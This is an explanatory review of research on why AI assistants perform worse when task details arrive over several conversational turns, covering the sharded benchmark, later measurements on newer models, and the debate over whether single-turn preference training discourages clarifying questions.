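# Why AI assistants fail in multi-turn conversations: preference training or deeper limitations

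## What goes wrong over several turns and how it is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models that people use through conversation. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. At each new turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies (its assistant history), and generates the next reply from that text. In these conversations, assistants often guess what a user wants when a question would have settled it, and they do worse on a task when its details arrive over several messages than when the same task is stated all at once.

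Researchers disagree about why AI assistants fail in multi-turn conversations. Some blame preference training, which rewards models late in development for single replies that people like. Others blame a shortage of conversation in the training data, the way models handle long inputs and build on their own earlier text, or users, whose messages often leave unclear what they want. Knowing what fails, and by how much, helps in choosing among these explanations.

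### Two failures in one conversation

A school maths problem shows both weaknesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in six short messages. The first message asked only for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries. The model made up four kinds of pastry, beginning with a chocolate croissant, and estimated calories for each instead of asking which pastries he had. Over the next five messages, the user explained that Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one, and that the normal ones have 600 and 450 calories. The correct answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000. At the fifth message, the model correctly calculated 40,000 for the rolls. At the sixth, it calculated 45,000 for the muffins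 and gave that as its final answer, without adding the calories from the rolls.

The first reply is a failure to ask, because the model answered an underspecified request, meaning one that lacked details needed to fulfil it as the user wanted. The last reply is a failure to combine, because the conversation by then contained every number the model needed. A model could have either problem alone. It might always ask sensible questions but still leave out a number at the end, or guess wrongly at the start but correct its answer once it had all the facts.

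Evidence that models fail to ask questions comes largely from studies of how they respond to real users. Laban and colleagues cite Shaikh and colleagues (2025), who found people 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions, and Herlihy and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 tends to answer directly even when a query is underspecified. Researchers call follow-up questions, clarifying questions and acknowledgements grounding acts because they build shared understanding. A newer benchmark, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), allows this failure to be scored separately. It labels each point in a conversation as underspecified or answerable, depending on whether the user has given enough detail yet. It has 423 conversations with 1,661 such points. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user supplies everything early, so a model cannot do well just by waiting for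 the last turn.

### How developers build an assistant

The competing explanations blame different stages of training, so the stages need a short description.

Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or continue with a list of further questions.

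In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to imitate example assistant replies. The model learns the format and tone of those replies, and how often to ask a question before answering.

Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of replies that people, or another model, judged better than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons to predict which reply a judge would prefer, then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs of replies, without a reward model.

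Many recent assistants also go through reasoning training. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, often in maths or programming, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The resulting reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that most training data is text completion or single-turn exchanges, whereas people use the finished models over many turns. They were explaining why their committee gave an award to the paper by Laban and colleagues at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Much of the later work on the failure to combine builds on that paper's method, the sharded test.

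### The sharded test

Laban and colleagues gave models the same task in two forms, once as a complete instruction and once in pieces, and compared the scores. They took the tasks from existing benchmarks and used a language model to split each instruction into segments and rewrite the segments as short conversational messages, called shards. The first shard states the overall goal, and the rest make sense in any order. The team dropped instructions that yielded fewer than three segments. They ran each remaining instruction ten times in its original wording, ten times with the shards pasted together, and ten times with the pasted shards shuffled. They kept an instruction only if both pasted versions reached at least 80% of the original's average score. Two of the researchers then reviewed every instruction by hand.

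Andrew's pastries became six shards, and the conversation ran as follows:

1. A simulated user opened with the goal. This user is itself a language model, GPT-4o-mini, with access to all the shards and to the conversation so far. At each turn it picks the shard that fits best, rephrases it and sends it, never more than one at a time.
2. Llama replied. Nothing in its input had warned it that more details would follow.
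3. A classifier, again GPT-4o-mini, sorted the reply into one of seven classes: answer attempt, clarification (a single question), interrogation (several questions), discussion, hedging between possible answers, refusal, or an empty reply. All six of Llama's replies counted as answer attempts.
4. For each attempt, an extraction step copied out the answer itself, such as the figure 45,000, and the benchmark's own checker compared it with the correct one.
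5. The conversation would have ended at the first correct answer. None came, so it ended when the shards ran out.

A conversation's score is the best score of any attempt in it, so Llama would have earned full marks if it had written 85,000 at any turn. This rule favours the piecemeal version, which allows up to six attempts at a six-shard problem, whereas the complete instruction allows one.

The next shard arrives whether or not the model asks for it, so a model gains little by asking good questions. One that asks three at once receives at most one shard in return. The test therefore directly measures the failure to combine shards, but it measures the failure to ask only through the harm that an early guess does later.

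The main experiment used three settings. In the full setting, the model got the original instruction in one prompt. In the concatenated setting, it got all the shards in one prompt, as a list. In the sharded setting, it got the shards over several turns. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing SQL database queries, producing calls to software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. The first four tasks have right and wrong answers, while captions and summaries were graded from 0 to 100. Each task had between 90 and 120 instructions.

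Language models generate text with an element of chance, so the same instruction can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per model and setting. If $N$ runs give the scores $S = \{S_1, \dots, S_N\}$, their three measures are

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

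$P$ is the average performance. $A$, the aptitude, is roughly the model's performance on a good run, and $U$, the unreliability, is the gap in performance between a good run and a bad one. The team calculates each measure per instruction, then averages over instructions.

A model that solves a maths problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0 on that problem. If it solves the problem in six of the ten runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. On right-or-wrong tasks, average unreliability is therefore close to the share of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The distinction is useful because an average score can drop for two different reasons. A model that falls from 90% to 60% may have become unable to solve a third of the problems it used to solve, or it may still be able to solve all of them, but not in every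 run.

### What the test found

The experiment ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models from eight developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worse on every task when it received the details over several turns. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the strongest models lost about the same share as the weak ones. The two reasoning models did no better than the others.

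The paper also describes the drop as 25 points, from 90 to 65, which looks inconsistent with 39% until one sees how the percentage arises. Laban and colleagues divide the sharded score by the full score for each model and task and then average those ratios. Their published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrate the calculation:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Loss from full to sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
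| Python | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 | 30% |
| SQL | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 | 55% |
| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 | 63% |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 16% |
| Maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 29% |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 | 20% |

In the maths row, the score fell from 90 to 64 points, a loss of 29%. Gemini lost an average of 35% over its six tasks, and the average loss over all 15 models was 39%. A fall of 25 points is consistent with a loss of 39% because the first is in points and the second is a proportion of the starting score. The scores of 90 and 65 are best read as a rounded example of what happens to a capable model on a task it handles well. Across the 15 models, the mean scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks were lower, about 84 in the full setting and 49 in the sharded one.

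Receiving the instruction in pieces mainly made the models less reliable. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude went from 83 to 71 and its unreliability from 13 to 50. More capable models were also more reliable when they received the complete instruction, but this advantage disappeared when it came in pieces. Because the models could often still do the task on a good run, an explanation of the failure has to account for why they so often didn't.

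In the concatenated setting, models were given all the shards at once and kept 95.1% of their full-setting performance. This rules out the explanation that performance fell over several turns because splitting and rewording the instructions had lost information. The smallest models kept between 86% and 92%, so a little of their loss probably does come from the wording.

Performance can drop in as few as two turns. In a side experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the team split 31 long instructions into between one and eight pieces each. Going from one piece to two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 and lowered its aptitude from 100 to 87. Splitting the instructions further made performance worse, but less steeply. These instructions were more complex than average, each with enough requirements for eight pieces, so splitting a simpler request in two might well do less harm.

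In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and they scored about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Each pair of sentences can be translated on its own, without revising the earlier ones. Laban and colleagues infer that performance drops when each new detail alters the entire solution, as a new condition alters a database query. They also tried repeating the user's earlier messages and reducing the randomness of the output, but this only partly helped.

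### Four behaviours in the transcripts

To see what was going wrong, Laban and colleagues searched the conversation records for patterns and identified four.

Models answer too early. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first answer attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the late group. The other four tasks had too little variation to analyse because the models mostly attempted an answer in the first turn, as the instructions required for captions and summaries. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because a conversation stops at the first correct answer. If the fractions refer to turns actually taken, a conversation that succeeds at its first attempt always counts as late.

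Answers also grew longer over the course of a conversation, and the final ones were between 20% and 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct answers were longer. Working Python programs averaged 850 characters in the sharded setting and 668 in the full one, and correct SQL queries averaged 129 and 113. The team interprets this as the model filling gaps with assumptions, then keeping them in its answer after the user has supplied the real details. Llama did something similar with Andrew's pastries, and was still adjusting the invented croissant at the fourth turn.

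Details from the middle of a conversation get less attention than those at either end. In the summary task, the model receives new documents at every turn and has to cite them. Summaries written at the second turn cited documents from the first and second turns almost equally. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to the newest documents and 13% to the oldest, but only 8% each to those from the second and third turns.

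The fourth pattern is that runs with longer replies score lower on average. For each model and instruction, Laban and colleagues ranked the ten runs by the average length of the model's replies. Across the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average and those with the longest scored 35.6. The difference was larger in SQL, 43.8 against 31.3, but in tool calls the runs with the longest replies scored higher. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. The comparison holds the problem constant, but failed runs also go on for more turns, and answers get longer in later turns, so failure could be causing some of the length.

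All four are correlations in records of finished conversations. They are good leads, and several of the disputed explanations start from one of them, but to show that a behaviour causes the loss, researchers have to change that behaviour and run the conversation again.

### How far the results carry over to real users

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a controlled stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. Their simulated user gives some information at every turn, has given all of it by the end, and never loses patience. The researchers expect larger losses in real conversations than those they report, because real conversations are messier.

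That is plausible but not certain. The shards are smaller than the messages many people would send, as the team concedes, and the simulated user seldom objects to a wrong answer, though a real person might. Some users also avoid the problem. When Chang and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, asked people to pass on fully specified instructions through a chat window, people gave the entire instruction 34% of the time.

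The tasks are less varied than the number of conversations suggests. All were in English, used only text, and had solutions that a program or a fixed rubric could grade, so the results do not extend to creative writing or open-ended advice. *Found in Conversation* (2026), a later study that uses the same test, notes that having about 100 instructions per task limits the precision of its estimates. Noise of that kind could account for differences of a few points between two models, but a loss of 39% is far too large to be explained that way.

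### Newer models

Laban and colleagues first released their paper in May 2025, and the models they tested are now old. The ICLR committee discussed this objection and judged the conclusions still relevant to current systems. Later measurements support that judgment. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The loss shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

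*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures, from tests of five models on 627 sharded instructions from the same six task families. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower on sharded instructions than on full ones by .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Scores for tool calls and SQL fell sharply in every model, while scores for summaries fell least. The drop in Python and maths depended much more on the model. Grok 4.5 scored highest on full instructions, but its drop was not the smallest, so skill with full instructions did not simply carry over to sharded ones.

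These differences are in points, not proportions, and they are not directly comparable with the 2025 results because Li and colleagues graded only the final answer and set the randomness of the output to its minimum. GPT-4o lost about 19 points in the newer study and about 28 in the earlier one. Comparing models within the newer study is safer. There, the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna is roughly 30% smaller than the gap for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. That improvement took two years, during which scores on single prompts climbed quickly.

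### When users change what they want

In the sharded test, the user has one fixed goal and reveals it gradually. People also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, a Microsoft Research study, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations that include all three behaviors. They took an existing problem as the user's final request and constructed a history that leads up to it. Along the way, the user may reveal a detail, revise one (a restaurant in New York becomes one in Brooklyn), or switch to a different task that shares some details with the old one (booking a restaurant after finding it). The final request always matches the original problem, so the original checker can grade the final answer.

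With each kind of change occurring twice, which makes seven turns, all nine models in the study lost between 16% and 23% of their maths accuracy. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The accuracies that Tack and colleagues report for GPT-5.5, in per cent, separate the kinds of change:

| What the user does | Maths | SQL | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the task at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
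| Reveals details in stages | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Switching tasks did the most harm in maths and SQL. Revealing details gradually, the only difficulty in the sharded test, lowered scores by just three points in maths but by 19 in web research, where the model has to find something that meets several conditions at once. The loss in maths is small compared with the large losses reported in 2025. Newer models may cope better when details arrive gradually, or two further details may be an easier test than the longer series of shards that Laban and colleagues used. The software column covers only 50 problems, so a four-point difference there is two problems. Three other models scored zero on software repair once the requests started changing. Tack and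 colleagues attribute such collapses to agents using up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through code, so the zeros are a poor measure of how well those models followed the user.

The study also separates the effect of changes in intent from that of conversation length. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn maths conversations with one change of each kind. When the researchers extended these to seven turns by having the user repeat earlier messages, accuracy was almost unchanged at 87.5%. It fell to 82.0% in seven-turn conversations with two changes of each kind. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 state, at the end of each turn, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations where the user had revealed two details and 82% where the user had switched tasks twice, so part of the loss comes from misreading the request, before any arithmetic.

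## The case that single-turn preference training is to blame

The best-known explanation for why assistants guess is the way developers collect preference data. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, describe the usual procedure. A rater reads the conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next reply, without seeing how the conversation would continue. A clarifying question may lead to a much better answer one turn later, but to the rater it looks like a non-answer, while a reply that assumes one reading of the request looks complete. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters favour the reply that looks complete even when it is presumptuous, and that models learn from those rankings to guess what the user means.

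"Single-turn" means that raters score one reply at a time, even when the conversation they read is long. A clarifying question therefore gets no credit for the later answer it makes possible.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, add that raters are not the users, so they may not know what the user wanted. They may also like longer, more detailed replies than users do, because users have to work through them. Raters may therefore score a long reply that covers several possibilities above a short clarifying question.

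Zhang and colleagues "speculate" that this is the cause, and Herlihy and colleagues "conjecture" it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) calls it likely that RLHF specifically inhibits a model's ability to ask questions, but cites only one earlier paper, *Grounding Gaps*, as evidence. Much of the argument's empirical support therefore comes from that paper.

### What the training objective rewards

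To fit the reward model $R$ used in RLHF, developers minimise, for each comparison, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the reply the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the rejected one. DPO uses a loss of the same form but calculates the scores from the assistant's own probabilities. Neither version contains a term for anything that happens after the reply.

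The assistant then learns to maximise the expected score of one reply, whereas a user cares about the conversation as a whole:

$$J_{\text{reply}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big], \qquad J_{\text{conversation}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\Big].$$

Here $u_t$ is what the user gains at turn $t$, minus the time and effort the turn takes, and $T$ is the number of turns. Herlihy and colleagues draw essentially this contrast. They add that the first average is over raters' ideas of what people want, while the second is over what users actually want. A question can have a low $R$ and still lead to a large sum.

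### A worked example

Suppose a user writes, "Plan me two days in Georgia." Of the people who send this message, 60% mean the country and 40% mean the American state. A good plan for the right place is worth 1 and a plan for the wrong place is worth 0. All the numbers are invented.

If raters judge the reply alone, a plan for the country scores 0.6 on average. Asking "Which Georgia do you mean?" scores 0.3, because it is a sensible start but contains no plan. Training on these scores therefore favours guessing which Georgia the user means over asking.

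Pairwise comparisons can turn this moderate advantage into near-certainty. Raters who had the country in mind prefer the plan, and the others prefer the question, so the plan wins 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices exactly scores the plan higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Preference training normally includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum of that objective, the odds of giving the plan rather than the question are $e^{0.41/\beta}$ times their starting value. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice in DPO, that factor is about 58, so a model that used to ask half the time would ask less than 2% of the time. Training may not reach the optimum, but the calculation shows how a mild majority among raters can produce a model that almost never asks. If the raters all overlook the American state, the plan wins every comparison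 and the pressure is even stronger.

Now consider the whole conversation. If the assistant asks, the user names the place and gets the right plan one turn later. That is worth 0.9, after deducting 0.1 for the extra turn. If the assistant guesses, 60% of users are satisfied at once. The other 40% have to object, and they end up with some value $r$, the value recovered after a wrong guess. Guessing is therefore worth $0.6 + 0.4r$, and asking is better only if

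$$0.9 > 0.6 + 0.4r, \qquad \text{that is, } r < 0.75.$$

In general, if the most likely reading has probability $p$ and asking is worth $A$, asking is better than guessing when $r < (A - p)/(1 - p)$. When one reading is 90% likely and asking is worth 0.9, the threshold is zero, so the assistant should always guess.

Guessing would also be the best choice in the Georgia case for a model that recovered perfectly. Its corrected plan would arrive one turn late, just as it would after a question, so $r$ would be 0.9 and guessing would be worth 0.96. The incentive in preference training can explain why models guess, but explaining why guessing hurts users so much also requires poor recovery.

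The value of $r$ in practice is uncertain. The sharded test gives a rough estimate, because models there usually guessed early and then received the missing details. The average losses of 39% and 33% would put $r$ at about 0.61 and 0.67, both below the 0.75 threshold, but the smaller losses of some newer models on Python tasks would make guessing the better policy. The comparison is loose because the threshold comes from invented numbers and the sharded test withholds several details at once. It also applies only when the user notices the mistake. A traveller will spot a plan for the wrong Georgia, but a wrong assumption inside a long program may go unnoticed, and then nothing is recovered.

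Single-turn rating does not obviously explain why recovery is poor. Raters often judge replies in the middle of a conversation, where they should prefer a reply that handles a correction properly. Such comparisons may be too rare to teach recovery, but the problem would then be the amount of conversation in the training data, not single-turn rating. Also, in one experiment discussed in the next section, DPO on single-turn data narrowed the multi-turn gap.

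### Models that can ask but rarely do

If the incentive argument is right, assistants should be able to recognise an unclear request and still answer it. Herlihy and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4. They used a language model to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% lacked information essential to a good answer. One, for example, asked for parking near 72nd Street but left out other important facts. GPT-4 asked questions and hedged more often as more information was missing, but direct answers were by far its most common response however much the query left out.

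The team then tested whether asking clarifying questions improved recommendations. Simulated users wanted films that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. GPT-4 either ran with its default instructions, was told to ask about at most three factors, or was told to hedge by giving options for each uncertain factor. Each reply was scored by the share of requirements its recommended films met. A question scored zero at the first turn because it recommended no film, but it led to much better recommendations at the second, especially when the request was very vague. Questions were also the shortest replies. Direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extended lists.

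This is a small-scale example of the incentive argument, but the experiment's design favours asking questions. The conversation ended as soon as GPT-4 recommended films, so a disappointed user couldn't object and, in the terms of the worked example, GPT-4 couldn't recover from a wrong guess. The simulated users also answered every question truthfully and never left the conversation. However, they couldn't add detail to a preference they had already stated, as a real person often could, and this worked against asking.

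When the team told GPT-4 to ask about important factors only if the user had left them out, it asked more about vague requests, answered complete ones directly, and made better recommendations. Just telling it to consider whether it had enough information changed little. So its default behaviour wasn't simply due to an inability to ask. But the team didn't compare GPT-4 before and after preference training, so the experiment can't show that RLHF caused that behaviour.

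*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a similar gap in ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that different actresses played in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when given the same questions to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of cases. Models asked even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

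Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards helpful-looking answers, but they did not test that. The models may have answered because the prompt asked them to. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent ability to spot ambiguity was a general tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. At least on these questions, it is simpler to suppose that GPT-4 missed the ambiguity than that it noticed it and held back a clarifying question.

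### *Grounding Gaps* and the effect of preference training

Testing whether preference training causes these failures requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made this comparison early in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, using models that are now several generations old.

The researchers began with 300 written conversations between people: 100 between a supporter and someone in emotional difficulty, 100 between an English teacher and a student, and 100 in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write its own message in that role. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the human and GPT-3.5 messages, and its labels were reasonably accurate when checked against human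 ones.

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The reductions were 64.3% for follow-up questions, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifying questions. The last figure comes from the teaching conversations alone, because GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in the other two settings. However, when GPT-3.5 played the teacher, it asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of its messages, almost the same as the human teachers' 12.0%.

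The researchers also measured whether the model used these acts in the same places as the person had. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarification. Two human counsellors who independently continued the same emotional-support conversations reached between 0.29 and 0.48, so even trained people often disagree about when to ask.

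To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tested it on the emotional-support conversations. Across ten checkpoints saved during SFT, they found no relationship between the amount of training and agreement with humans. They then ran DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the best agreement and saved ten more. Agreement fell as DPO went on. Its correlation with training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarification, an average of −0.79.

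They also tested versions of Llama 7B that another group had trained on human preferences, some with DPO and some with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF. On average, the DPO versions used grounding acts 12.1% less often than the SFT version, and the PPO versions used them 7.0% less often. Agreement with humans fell by around 40% in both cases.

These results made *Grounding Gaps* the standard citation for the claim that preference training discourages questions. The frequencies in its tables, given here as a percentage of messages in the emotional-support conversations, are more mixed:

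| Who wrote the message | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.87 | 12.89 | 3.05 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 20.03 | 12.08 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | 15.99 | 19.11 | 0.93 |
| Llama 7B, base model | 15.59 | 15.28 | 3.01 |
| Llama 7B, SFT | 15.21 | 16.73 | 2.24 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and DPO | 11.21 | 16.11 | 2.11 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and PPO | 12.12 | 14.05 | 2.58 |

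The clearest support for the argument is that follow-up questions became rarer after preference training in every comparison. But in Mistral, acknowledgements and clarifying questions both became more common after DPO. Summed across the three types, the share of messages with a grounding act rose from 32.6% to 36.0%, though the placement of those acts matched the human supporters' less closely. In Llama, clarifying questions fell more during SFT than during DPO, and they rose after PPO. These changes in clarifying questions could be noise, because they involve few messages and the margins of error for the two Mistral models overlap, but they do not show that preference training makes clarifying questions rarer.

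Agreement with one particular supporter is also an indirect measure of how good the help is, because a message can be helpful even if the original supporter did something else. Shaikh and colleagues did not measure whether the person got better help. The steady fall across checkpoints is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, but the ten checkpoints come from one training run. Role-played emotional support also differs from helping a user who has left a detail out of a database query.

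In a further experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge where appropriate, without overdoing it. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate, but the model's timing was still a poor match for the humans'. This complicates the simplest version of the argument, because if preference training had merely suppressed a sound sense of when to ask, the instruction should have restored more of it. Herlihy and colleagues got better results with a similar instruction, perhaps because a missing film preference is easier to identify than the right moment for a question in a counselling session.

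### How raters and reward data treat questions

The incentive argument depends on raters preferring answers to questions. Shaikh and colleagues checked this in UltraFeedback, the preference data they used to train Mistral. Questions appeared in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones, a difference far too large to be chance in a dataset of that size.

The preferences in UltraFeedback are synthetic, so the finding concerns a model's judgments, not those of human raters. The count also included any question in the assistant's reply, whether it asked for a missing detail or offered more help at the end. Raters can also be right to prefer a reply without a question. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that preference datasets contain too many well-specified requests, for which an immediate answer is best. If so, raters could judge every comparison correctly and still produce a model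 that asks too little, because few requests in its training data called for a question. The remedy would then be to include more requests that need clarification, which may not require rating longer conversations.

Human ratings offer only indirect evidence on this point. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings of first replies by 1,396 people. Length, formatting and the language of refusal were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people had been asked about, such as factuality and helpfulness. A clarifying question is usually short and has little formatting, which may lower its rating. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may favour longer and more confident replies over cautious ones. Movva et al., in *What's in My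 Human Feedback?*, found that users of LMArena, a similar public site, tend to vote against refusals. Clarifying questions also give no answer, but they can lead to one, so raters may well treat them differently from refusals.

Not all the evidence suggests that raters punish caution. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians. Surface features, including length, clarity and completeness, explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Whether a reply refused or used escalation language explained almost none of their choices. Neither behaviour is the same as asking a clarifying question, but if clinicians strongly disliked any reply that held back from answering, these results should have shown some sign of it.

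Existing datasets could provide more direct evidence. *Amulet* (2025) examined HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic, and found that the preferred and rejected replies performed different dialogue acts, or kinds of conversational move, in 77% of pairs. Testing the incentive argument would also require knowing which acts were preferred, broken down by whether the request was underspecified.

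### Users who would rather have an answer

Raters might also favour immediate answers because users do. Someone who asks for a plan may prefer correcting a provisional one to answering a question first. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that some users will not find a better answer worth the effort. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose labelling replies by simulating later turns, but they also favour the direct answer when it and a question do equally well.

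People probably differ in how much they like follow-up questions. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark for how likable users find a model, includes one user profile that dislikes them and another that likes a best guess followed by exactly one question. Its designers wrote these profiles, so they illustrate plausible preferences but don't show how common those preferences are.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) provides better evidence about real people. The experiment gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation immediately, and the other half received one after answering two questions about their preferences. After the whole exchange, those who had been asked questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt better understood. They also found that answering took little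 effort. These results match the incentive argument's prediction that people think better of a question once they have seen what it leads to.

But the questions in that study were unusually good. For each decision, the researchers generated three candidate questions and kept the one they rated highest, and participants only had to pick between two options to answer. The comparison also put guessing at a disadvantage. In the group that was asked nothing, the recommendation followed randomly chosen preferences, and participants could request changes but never received a revised answer. A guess followed by a quick, accurate correction might have pleased them as much as being asked questions first.

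Zheng and colleagues also found a problem with judging the whole exchange. Two of each participant's three recommendations broke a requirement that the participant had been given, for example by proposing an installation in two weeks when the deadline was one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent less time reading. Being asked questions seems to have made people more confident in the answer than its quality justified. Replacing ratings of single replies with ratings of whole conversations could therefore reward questions partly for the impression they create.

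The burden a question places on the user also depends on its form. In a small study for *ProCompNav* (2026), a system that finds a particular object from an ambiguous request, all 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions to open-ended ones. The median answer time was 2.7 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.3 seconds for open-ended ones. In a second study, 14 of 20 participants preferred to get the questions all at once rather than at intervals. In the worked example, a quicker question raises the value of asking above 0.9 and makes guessing harder to justify.

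A benchmark that scores whole conversations has to set a penalty for asking questions, and that choice partly determines which models score well. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalises irrelevant questions lightly at the start of a conversation and more heavily as the user reveals more, because an unscaled penalty would push models towards making assumptions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) shows the opposite risk, which is taking too many turns. On its factual questions, K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but received a strongly negative score because it took so many turns. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. But GPT-4.1 was one of the models that almost never asked questions in Su and Cardie's test. The same model can therefore appear to be good at judging when to ask or too ready to guess, depending on the task and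 how researchers score it.

A best guess followed by one question would suit many of these users. Raters can reward it immediately, and it shows the user which assumption to correct. But its value still depends on $r$, because when the guess is wrong, the model has to abandon it and build a new answer from the user's reply.

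## The case that training data contain too little conversation

Assistants may be poor at conversation because their training data contain little of it. On this view, rewarding single replies does no special damage, because a model trained on the same data would struggle under any objective. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) argue that openly published training recipes consist mainly of single exchanges, and that developers who do include conversations rarely check what those conversations contribute.

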